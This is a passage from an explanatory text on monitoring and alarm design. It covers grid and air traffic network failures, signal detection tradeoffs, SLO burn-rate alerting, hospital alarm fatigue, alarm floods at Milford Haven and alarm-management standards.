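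The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second view. MISO used a program that calculates the state of the grid from scattered measurements. Shortly after noon, the program stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. By the time staff noticed, a second line had tripped in a neighbouring coordinator's area. MISO did not receive that line's status, so the results were wrong again. The program was working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade became unstoppable.

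### The flight stoppage of 13 November 2026

Another monitor failed silently in November 2009, when an upgrade to routers that direct data through the American air traffic control network delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

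The same network, which the contractor L3Harris now runs, caused a much larger stoppage on 13 November 2026. Controllers began to lose radio and radar data intermittently at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA halted departures nationwide at 3:54 and let them resume at 8:15, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and controllers brought them down safely with the radio and radar that still worked. The halt came early enough to protect those on board, but airlines still cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

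Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives the agency's early account. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed older equipment and destabilised communications at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The FAA identified two possible sources, a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a router, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocked both sites, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. The network was receiving only 200 to 250 attempts a second, so an operator would have had to know the older equipment's limits to recognise the danger.

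The parties dispute the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Cisco, whose routers the flood overwhelmed, says the two types can work together if a contractor integrates them properly. In its view, L3Harris put Juniper routers in the wrong part of the network with the broadcasting function switched on. Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says its router worked as L3Harris had configured it. All three companies have reason to blame someone else, and so does the FAA, which oversees L3Harris. On 2 December the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it (MeriTalk, *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide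 Ground Stop*).

Counting messages by site would have been useful whichever account is right, because they all involve a flood of messages. Yet Hindustan Times reports that hours passed before an FAA employee helped to pinpoint El Dorado, and Cisco found that L3Harris's delay in detecting the instability prolonged the disruption. Duffy also called the monitoring inadequate. Asked about staffing, L3Harris said its operations centre is fully staffed around the clock, but that does not show what the staff could see.

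In his preliminary account to Congress, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described another gap. The technician at El Dorado had already failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned in November, he did not know that the primary fibre line had a fault. He went ahead with the work, which sent a flood of messages through a backup line and into the rest of the network. If Bedford is right, a direct reading of the fibre line's condition would have given the technician a reason to stop before the flood began. Primary and backup lines need separate readings, because messages may still get through on one when the other has failed.

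Afterwards the government and its contractor argued over who could see the records. "I can't get the logs because they own it," Duffy told senators, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris says that it gave the FAA full access and that officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Even by its account, that was too late to help anyone on shift on the 13th. A customer who can see only the two ends of a contractor's link can tell that messages are disappearing but not which device in the middle is losing them. Duffy wants an outside company to help monitor the network. This could help if that company takes its own measurements and FAA operators see them live, but if it only receives L3Harris's readings, it will miss whatever those readings miss.

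### Checking that one operator can see both sides

A team can check one connection on its map in an afternoon, starting with the one whose loss would do the most harm.

1. Sit down with an operator who works night shifts, using that person's normal screens and passwords.
2. Ask the operator to show the load, the failures and the age of the data on each side of the connection. Time any answer that takes a phone call, and make the call at night.
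3. Ask what each indicator physically measures. Mark any that report only a command.
4. In a test system or an agreed maintenance period, slow the connection down and then cut it. See whether the operator can tell which side has the problem.
5. Switch to the backup and see whether the operator notices that the primary has gone.
6. Stop the monitoring software without warning the operator, and time how long it takes for someone to find out.
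7. Compare these times with the time budget. If another organisation holds a missing reading, write live access to it into the next contract, along with the right to copy the logs.

The team should repeat the check whenever either side changes its equipment, its software or its supplier.

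## Deciding when an alarm should sound

Operators cannot watch every reading from every connection, so a designer has to choose which readings should set off an alarm, and at what value. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real failures but interrupts operators more often when nothing is wrong.

### Sensitivity, threshold and cost

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, describes the tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a measurement separates failures from normal operation. The threshold is the value at which the alarm sounds. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only better sensitivity can reduce both.

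Suppose the invented shop measures how long payments take. They average 200 milliseconds in a normal minute and 350 in a failing one, and in both cases the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The two averages are three standard deviations apart, a sensitivity written as d′ = 3.

| Alarm sounds above | Failing minutes caught | Normal minutes with a false alarm |
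|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 300 ms | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 350 ms | 50% | 0.1% |

None of these thresholds works well. If the engineers averaged the replies over four minutes instead of one, random variation would fall by half, provided each minute varies independently. Sensitivity would double, and a threshold of 275 milliseconds would catch 99.9% of failures with false alarms in 0.1% of normal periods. But the operators could lose up to four minutes of their time budget waiting for the average.

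The best threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a failure is under way, the alarm should sound when

*p* × cost of a missed failure > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Engineers respond less promptly after many false alarms, so the threshold for an alarm can't be set only by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed failure. If a false alarm wastes £50 of an engineer's time and a missed failure loses a shop £50,000 in sales, that comparison implies that the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a failure is above about one in 1,000, and that the shop should accept almost 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

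### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

When real failures are rare, most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one minute in 10,000 contains a real failure, and a detector catches 99% of those minutes and sounds wrongly in 0.1% of the others. Over a million minutes, or nearly two years, it will catch 99 of the 100 failing minutes and sound in about 1,000 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 99 of its about 1,100 alarms, or 9%, will be real.

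Many people would guess 99% because they confuse the share of failures that set off the alarm with the share of alarms that come from failures. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools for the teams that watch for computer intrusions, credits Axelsson with formalising it for their field. According to the survey, the fallacy remains a primary reason security analysts face so many false alerts two decades later.

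Catching more failures would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% of normal minutes would make about half of its alarms real. At the 0.1% rate, one detector gives about ten false alarms a week, and fifty give 72 a day.

### Requiring a second signal

Waiting until two detectors both sound can cut false alarms. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, both will sound in 98 of the 100 failing minutes but in only about one of the 999,900 normal ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to 99%, but the system misses one more failing minute.

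Most of that gain disappears if the same thing can set off both detectors. The table assumes they still catch 98 failing minutes together.

| First detector's false alarms whose cause also sets off the second | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), a hospital study, describes a false alarm in which a single cause corrupted two signals. A patient's movement, probably something like brushing teeth, made most of the heart traces look like a dangerous rhythm. It also corrupted the breathing signal, which showed 162 breaths a minute. Anyone who took the breathing rate as confirmation of the alarm would have been wrong about both the breathing and the heart rhythm. Arterial pressure and blood oxygen, which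 come from separate sensors, both showed a normal pulse.

The shop's engineers would make a similar mistake if they combined two counts from the same logging system, because a fault in the logs could distort both. A single fault is less likely to distort both a count from the logs and a test purchase made from outside the network. In a cascade, however, a confirming signal from another system may not appear until the failure has reached that system. When the time budget is short, it may be better to act on one signal with a response that does little harm if the signal is wrong.

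### Alarms based on harm to users

Software teams can also avoid many false alarms by measuring whether the service is working for customers. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes their usual method. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days", which permits 0.1% of requests to fail. The alarm should sound when the service is using up those permitted failures too quickly.

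The simplest rule is to sound the alarm whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. Google calculates that this could produce 144 alarms a day from a service that still met its target. Requiring the problem to last continuously for an hour is worse, because a complete outage would use 140% of the month's permitted errors before the alarm sounded. Even if the problem had to last only ten minutes, a service that failed completely for five minutes in every ten would never set off the alarm.

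Google instead uses the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the permitted error rate. At a burn rate of 1, a service uses up its permitted errors at the end of the 30 days. If the permitted rate is 0.1%, an error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at that rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the permitted errors. At that rate, the service would use all of them in about two days.

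| Permitted errors used | Long window | Short window | Error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1.44% | Call an engineer now |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 0.6% | Call an engineer now |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 0.1% | Deal with it the next working day |

The alarm sounds only if the error rate is above the limit in both windows. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter. If it were used alone, the alarm could continue for up to an hour after a repair because the average would still include the old errors. An operator could not easily tell whether the repair had worked. The short window shows whether errors are still occurring, so the alarm can stop about five minutes after the errors end.

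A worse failure sets off the alarm sooner. With the one-hour window, the delay in minutes is 60 × 14.4 divided by the actual burn rate, if there were no errors beforehand. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and triggers the alarm in 52 seconds, while an error rate of 5% takes 17 minutes.

The method needs plenty of traffic. A service that gets ten requests an hour is allowed only seven failures in 30 days, so a single failure uses nearly 14% of that allowance and sets off an alarm. Google suggests monitoring related services together or adding artificial requests, like the shop's test purchases, but either can hide a real failure. In a group, for example, one service might fail completely without raising the overall error rate enough to set off an alarm.

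Whether an alarm works also depends on the reliability target. With a target of 90%, a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the month's permitted errors in an hour, so an alarm set to sound at 2% an hour could never sound. With a target of 99.999%, a complete outage uses all the permitted errors in 26 seconds. Google says the only defence then is to make a complete outage very unlikely, for example by trying each change on 1% of users first.

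### What these alarms miss early in a cascade

Customers are often the last to notice a cascade. When payments in the invented shop began to slow, some would have failed on the first try and succeeded on the second. A burn-rate alarm that counts completed payments would treat those as successes, although each one required two database lookups. When the transformer near Granada tripped, Spain's electricity customers still had power, but it was already too late for operators to act.

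An alarm based on a one-hour average failure rate can sound too late for operators to act, even when a few customers are affected early. If traffic is steady and 2% of requests fail for half an hour before the whole service collapses, the average reaches the 1.44% alarm threshold about 16 seconds after the collapse. The alarm works as designed, but operators get no warning before the service fails.

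To catch cascades, a team also needs alarms on the conditions that let failure spread, such as a high share of retries among database lookups, or too little capacity to carry the load if the largest server failed. These give earlier warning but also bring back the false alarms, because retries often rise and fall again without causing harm. Each alarm should therefore have a response that is worth making even if the warning is wrong, such as the automatic cap on retries.

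### The "cry wolf" effect

The cost formula no longer holds if people learn from false alarms not to respond. To measure this "cry wolf" effect, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

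A very sensitive detector can be nearly useless if operators match their response rate to the share of its alarms that are real. Only 9% of alarms are real for the detector that catches 99 of 100 failing minutes, so an operator who answered 9% of them at random would respond to about nine of the 99 real ones. A less sensitive detector might catch only 80 failing minutes but give just ten false alarms, so that 89% of its alarms are real. The same operator would then respond to about 71 real ones. This example extrapolates well beyond the reliabilities that Bliss and colleagues tested in their experiment, and control-room staff have more at stake than students do. If operators respond to every alarm, the first detector is still the better choice, so a designer has to find out how they behave.

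Experiments disagree about whether people comply less often with alerts when more of them are false. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a flying task while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less often and did better at the flying task, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. That article also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

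Experienced staff at work may not behave like these volunteers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, the researchers found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Of the five control facilities they compared, those with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

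That last finding may explain the result. The controllers were watching the traffic anyway, so they had often already seen the problem themselves when the alert came. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 relied on alarms to tell them that a line had tripped, and people who rely on alarms in this way have less information for deciding whether to believe one.

False alarms can also make work harder for people who keep responding to them. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied conflict alerts, almost all of which experts classed as false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said false alerts reduced their situation awareness.

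### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Most field evidence on false alarms comes from hospitals, where staff use the term "alarm fatigue" for becoming less responsive to alarms. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false.

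A single patient, whose heartbeat showed only faintly on most of the traces, produced 45% of the reviewed alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too. The false-alarm rate varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for a slow ventricular rhythm. Studies elsewhere have found very different rates, so a hospital cannot assume that the San Francisco figure applies to its own monitors. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false.

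Some of these false alarms came from poor sensitivity. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven available traces. Software that used all seven traces could have avoided most of these false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

Other alarms came from thresholds that did not suit the patient. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the high-rate alarm was set at 130. Nobody changed that setting or the alarm for an irregular rhythm that doctors already knew about, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

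Even a true alarm may not need a response. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept the alarms for all 12 of these episodes. A 30-second delay would have removed a few more, but staff would have lost half a minute in every emergency, which Drew and colleagues consider too extreme.

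### Ignored alarms and harm to patients

Drew and colleagues measured how accurate the alarms were, but not how staff responded to them. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) did measure responses, in a study of 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% of the alarms were for technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff responded to half of the most severe clinical alarms within 11 seconds, and to half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds.

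Response times got longer as alarms became more frequent, but only slightly for severe alarms. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the median response to a severe alarm, compared with about five for less severe alarms. Staff seem to have prioritized the alarms that mattered most. Busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms, so even this small delay may have had another cause. A response was counted when someone confirmed the alarm on the monitor, which doesn't show whether the patient got the right care.

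Other studies look worse, though their figures are harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, classed 58% of responses as ineffective because the nurses ignored, delayed, silenced or switched off the alarm without investigating it. If most of those alarms were false, many of the nurses may have been right. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 69 of 92 staff said frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Seventeen had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm, but the survey does not establish that an ignored alarm caused it.

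Security teams have a similar gap in their evidence. The 2026 survey of their tools defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision. A team can easily count these alerts, but the count doesn't show how many were real attacks or what damage followed.

The most direct evidence of harm comes from investigations of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in an American hospital in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. No one working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Food and Drug Administration have also attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. These cases are good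 evidence that alarm fatigue can kill, but not of how often it does or how many of those patients would have lived if there had been fewer alarms.

Attempts to reduce alarm fatigue have not settled this either. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine intensive care studies. In one, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, fitting the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* measured response times before and after a programme in two units and found no improvement, but the analysis excluded responses slower than 20 seconds, the ones most likely to matter in an emergency.

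A lower alarm count doesn't by itself show that the alarms have improved, because a hospital can achieve it by raising thresholds until the monitors miss real emergencies. To find out whether this has happened, the hospital has to review each emergency, rather than each alarm, and check whether an alarm sounded, how long it took someone to come, and whether they came because of the alarm. A control room can do the same with its own incidents.

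## Keeping alarms readable when hundreds arrive at once

Even if every alarm in a control room were accurate, a cascade could set off more of them than anyone can read. Engineers have good reason to put separate alarms on a pump, the flow in the pipe beyond it, the tanks it fills and the equipment it cools, because each alarm usually points to a different problem. But if the pump stops, all of them sound within minutes, and the operator has to work out that they share one cause while they are still arriving.

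Alarms are also easy to add. Hollifield notes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that one temperature sensor may come with a dozen types of alarm, which an engineer can switch on by ticking boxes. Five hundred such sensors would have 6,000 possible alarms.

Engineers call such a surge an alarm flood. In the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a flood starts when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the ten-minute count falls below five. Because the two limits differ, a rate that hovers around ten counts as one long flood instead of many short ones.

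In *Alarming discoveries*, Hollender, Evans and colleagues (2016) describe two ways alarm floods arise. When staff have shut down or are cleaning part of a plant, alarms meant for normal operation go off unnecessarily. When a fault disrupts one piece of equipment after another, each sets off its own alarms. Both can happen at once, and the unnecessary alarms then hide the ones that matter. One petrochemical plant they describe averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes over six months but sometimes had more than 100 in ten minutes.

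### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's oil refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the catalytic cracker, a large unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. It exploded about five hours later.

The storm had interrupted the flow of oil through the unit. As levels fell in a row of connected vessels, the control system closed valves to stop them from emptying. When the flow returned, liquid entered a column called the debutaniser, but the valve at the column's outlet stayed shut. The column filled, and its relief valves released hydrocarbons into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The drum meant to catch liquid in that system overfilled. Liquid then surged into a corroded pipe that was not built to carry it, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes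 of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

Hollender and colleagues report that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated, and its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. As with the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, operators needed a second measurement to show that the indication was wrong. Liquid was entering the debutaniser but almost none was reaching the next column, so a display comparing the flow into and out of each vessel would have shown where it was collecting. HSE found that the control room's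 graphics gave no such overview of the process, and that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might not have prevented the explosion, because the flare system was already filling with liquid by then. An overview could have helped much earlier, when the operators still had hours to shut the unit down. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running, and a change the company had made to the plant without assessing the consequences. Better displays would not have directly corrected either problem, but operators who could see a column filling would have had a stronger reason to shut the unit down.

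### What the standards ask for

Accidents like this one led the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, to publish its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2, which treats alarm management as work that continues as long as the plant runs. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the second edition, and ISA has since begun work on a third. The international standard, IEC 62682, is based on ISA's. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) updates the 2014 edition with minor technical changes that follow ISA's revision.

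All three are based on the rule that an alarm must require a response from the operator. "Pump 4 has stopped" is an alarm if someone needs to start the spare. If pump 4 stops every night on schedule, the same message only records an event. EEMUA treats alerts, events and prompts separately, and these can appear on other displays without interrupting anyone.

To apply the rule, a team of engineers and operators reviews the alarms one by one, which the standards call rationalisation. According to Hollender and colleagues, IEC 62682 requires the team to identify each alarm's probable cause, the recommended action, and the consequence of doing nothing or doing the wrong thing. For a high-level alarm on a tank, the entry might read "outlet blocked; open the bypass; the tank overflows in 15 minutes". If nobody can think of an action, the team should remove the alarm. Hollifield says this review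 usually cuts the number of configured alarms by 50% to 75%, though he worked for a company that sold such reviews.

The team also gives each alarm a priority, based on how bad the consequence would be and how soon it would happen. Teams usually aim for about 80% of the alarms that sound to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half are high priority, an operator learns very little from the label during an alarm flood.

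The IChemE Safety Centre, which belongs to Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, sets out the main targets.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target |
|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1, with about 2 as the limit of acceptable |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 |

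The ISA and IEC standards set the peak at ten alarms, and EEMUA's third edition gives a more lenient figure of 20. The targets suit large process plants with a central control room, and the Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

A plant can meet most of these targets and still overwhelm its operators. In an example from Hollifield, a control room averages 138 alarms a day for a week, or 0.96 every ten minutes. But the week includes a 40-minute flood with 118 alarms and a 30-minute flood with 134. If the operators could handle ten alarms every ten minutes, they would have missed 182 during the floods. The floods took up only 70 minutes, or 0.7% of the week, so the plant would also meet the target for time in flood. Only the peak rate would reveal the problem. Managers assessing how an alarm system performs in a cascade should therefore look at the worst ten minutes before any average.

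### Which numbers rest on experiment

The average of one alarm every ten minutes comes from practitioners' reasoning about how long a response takes. The IChemE Safety Centre allows ten minutes for an operator to assess the situation, act and see the reading recover. Hollifield says that one alarm in ten minutes is likely to be acceptable and that two are the most an operator can manage.

He also explains why no single alarm rate can be right. A high-level alarm on a tank with three pipes leading in and three leading out could mean that any of the six flows is wrong, alone or with others, which makes 63 possible combinations. An operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. Handling several alarms for stopped pumps, each with a spare ready to start, would take less than ten minutes.

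The flood limit has more experimental support, although the main experiments came after ISA published its standard. Researchers at Louisiana State University put students in charge of a simulated liquid pipeline and varied the number of alarms. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that performance was flat at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the alarms began to queue. Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2010) described the drop in performance between ten and 20 as severe. The journal article of the same title (2015) recommended no more than one alarm a minute.

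Those tests lasted only ten minutes each. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), pipeline operators ran one-hour scenarios at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms every ten minutes. Control Global reports that operators slowed only slightly until the rate reached 30.

The students and professionals faced different mixes of alarms, so the results don't show that professionals can handle 25 alarms in ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a third of the students' alarms were high priority, while the professionals' alarms followed the standards' distribution. The students faced about 3.3 high-priority alarms when they received ten alarms in ten minutes, while the professionals faced only about 1.5 when they received 30. Experience still mattered. When professionals repeated part of the students' test, they did about as well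 as the students at ten alarms and were about twice as fast at 20.

The experiments support ten alarms in ten minutes as a cautious limit when the responses are fairly simple. They did not test the other figures, such as the five alarms that end a flood, the 1% of time in flood or the 80–15–5 split, which appear to rest on judgement. A count of alarms also doesn't measure everything an operator has to do. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies vs. Alarm rate* (2010) found that the standards' rates did not match operators' actual workloads.

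### Dead bands and delays

Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around the threshold. If a tank's alarm sounds above 80% and clears below 80%, ripples on the surface can set it off dozens of times in a few minutes. A dead band lowers the level at which the alarm clears, for example to 77%. A delay keeps the alarm from sounding until the level has stayed above 80% for, say, ten seconds.

Either can remove many alarms. In Hollifield's data from one plant, two badly configured alarms sounded about 48,000 times in 30 days, or about once every 54 seconds. His employer found that rapidly repeating alarms made up 52% of the total across 15 projects at power plants.

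These settings do much less in a cascade, when levels and temperatures cross their thresholds and stay there. Hollender and colleagues say that well-chosen limits, dead bands and delays cannot by themselves prevent alarm floods.

### Alarms that depend on the state of the plant

A low-flow alarm is useless when someone has stopped the pump for repairs. Software can account for this by sounding the alarm only when the flow is low and the pump is meant to be running. If the pump fails unexpectedly, the operator still needs an alarm for the pump itself, but may not need 15 low-flow alarms as well.

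The software may record a unit's state incorrectly. If it lists a running unit as shut down for cleaning, it will silence real alarms. The state should therefore come from measurements, such as the current drawn by a pump's motor.

### Suppressing alarms for a while

Operators can "shelve" a distracting alarm, such as one from a broken sensor. The control system hides the alarm for a fixed time and then brings it back, because an operator handling an emergency is likely to forget about it. The next shift also needs a list of the shelved alarms.

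Engineers can also set up alarm suppression in advance. When a compressor trips, the flow and pressure downstream will fall, so the software can hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms for ten minutes. It should then check that both do fall. If the pressure stays up after the compressor has supposedly stopped, the operator needs to know, and a system that only hides low-pressure alarms will not show this.

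EEMUA's guide includes an example of a hazard study for alarm suppression, in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and then the alarms it proposes to hide. The guide also covers automatic load shedding, which hides less important alarms when too many arrive. Load shedding is crude because the plant's designers set alarm priorities for one problem at a time. A low-priority alarm on a drain pump may become the most important one if the cascade is filling the drum that the pump empties.

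### Marking the first alarm

A display can highlight the first alarm of a flood, which EEMUA calls a "first-up" alarm. This works well when any of several protective devices could have stopped a machine and the operator wants to know which acted first.

Marking the first alarm works less well across a whole plant. Suppose a cooling pump begins to fail. Its alarm has a 30-second delay, but a sensitive temperature alarm on the reactor sounds after 20 seconds. The display would mark the reactor alarm as first, and an operator might spend several minutes looking for a fault there. Hollender and colleagues warn that misleading secondary alarms can appear first for reasons like this. The display should therefore label the alarm "first alarm" and not "cause". Algorithms that rank likely causes use more evidence than the order in which alarms arrive.

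### Overview displays

An overview display shows the condition of the whole plant on one screen, usually through a few dozen important measurements. For each vessel, it might show the level, the flows in and out, and the last half hour's trend. During an alarm flood, the operator can check this display before opening the alarm list. Hollifield complains that most control screens are little more than numbers scattered over a piping diagram, so operators have to compare them from memory.

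The display should keep the same layout whatever happens, because operators find readings faster when they know where to look. It must also show the flows between vessels, which would have helped at Milford Haven.

### Sorting 120 alarms into six groups

Grouping by dependency combines the alarm list with the dependency map. In a hypothetical chemical plant, a cooling-water pump stops at 2:00 a.m. At 2:03, for an unrelated reason, a steam valve sticks open on the heater that warms raw material before it enters the reactor. By 2:08, the operator has 120 alarms. The software groups the alarms by equipment and uses the map to check which groups the pump failure could have caused.

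| Group | Alarms | Does it depend on the cooling water? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pump | 9 | It supplies the water |
| Reactor | 34 | Yes |
| Distillation column | 41 | Yes, to condense vapour |
| Compressor | 18 | Yes, to cool its bearings |
| Flare system | 11 | Yes, because it receives gas from the column |
| Feed heater | 7 | No |

The operator reads six lines instead of 120, and can open any of them to see the alarms inside. Five have a common explanation that doesn't account for the sixth, the heater, so the operator starts the standby pump and sends a colleague to shut off the steam by hand. That takes eight minutes, and the steam is off by 2:16. If it had stayed on until 2:23, the overheated feed would have ruined the contents of the reactor.

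Now suppose an engineer had added a rule after an earlier cooling failure. For 15 minutes after a cooling pump stops, the software files every high-temperature alarm on the feed line under "reactor". The rule seemed reasonable because the reactor had caused all the temperature alarms in that failure. This time, it moves the heater's seven alarms into the reactor's group, which grows to 41. The display shows five groups, and the pump appears to explain all of them.

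The operator has the standby pump running by 2:12 and waits five minutes for temperatures to fall. Most do, but at 2:17 the reactor is still getting hotter. The operator then finds the heater alarms and sends the colleague, who shuts off the steam at 2:25, two minutes too late. A plain list of 120 alarms would have been hard to read, but it would have included the heater alarms.

The software could release an alarm from its group if the alarm persisted after the pump had recovered. But with a five-minute wait, it would release the heater's alarms at 2:17, no earlier than the operator noticed the problem unaided. A safer rule would require a link on the dependency map before one group can absorb another's alarms, and would keep every high-priority alarm visible outside its group. Engineers can test a rule by taking a recorded alarm flood, adding a few alarms that the original fault could not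 have caused, and checking whether an operator can still find them.

### Do these aids help operators?

The Louisiana experiments also compared ways of arranging the alarm list. Uhack found that participants acknowledged and responded to alarms significantly faster when the display sorted the alarms into categories. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, the students performed about 40% better at the higher alarm rate when alarms were grouped by priority than when they were listed in order of arrival. Operators often say they prefer the list in order of arrival, so a designer who relies only on their stated preference may choose the slower display.

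The benefit may be smaller in a real control room. Chemical Processing suggests that grouping might help only when many high-priority alarms arrive, and not many did in the professionals' test. These experiments also sorted alarms by priority, not dependency. In the invented plant, sorting by priority could put alarms from the reactor and the heater side by side without showing whether they shared a cause. The results therefore do not show whether grouping by dependency, suppression or an overview would help, or whether operators would notice when one of them was wrong.

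Evidence from working plants is harder to interpret. Hollender and colleagues describe an offshore gas plant where unplanned shutdowns fell from 25 a year to six after engineers reduced the alarm rate. But Hollender and colleagues wrote for ABB, which sells alarm systems, and they did not compare the plant with a similar one without the changes. Engineers who study their alarms closely also tend to find and repair faulty equipment, which could account for some of the improvement.

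### Software that recognises a flood

Software can also learn to recognise alarm floods from past examples. EEMUA's guide has an appendix on such methods, including pattern recognition and neural networks. Engineers label recorded floods with their causes, and the software compares each new flood with the labelled ones. One simple measure of similarity divides the number of alarms that two floods have in common by the number that appear in either.

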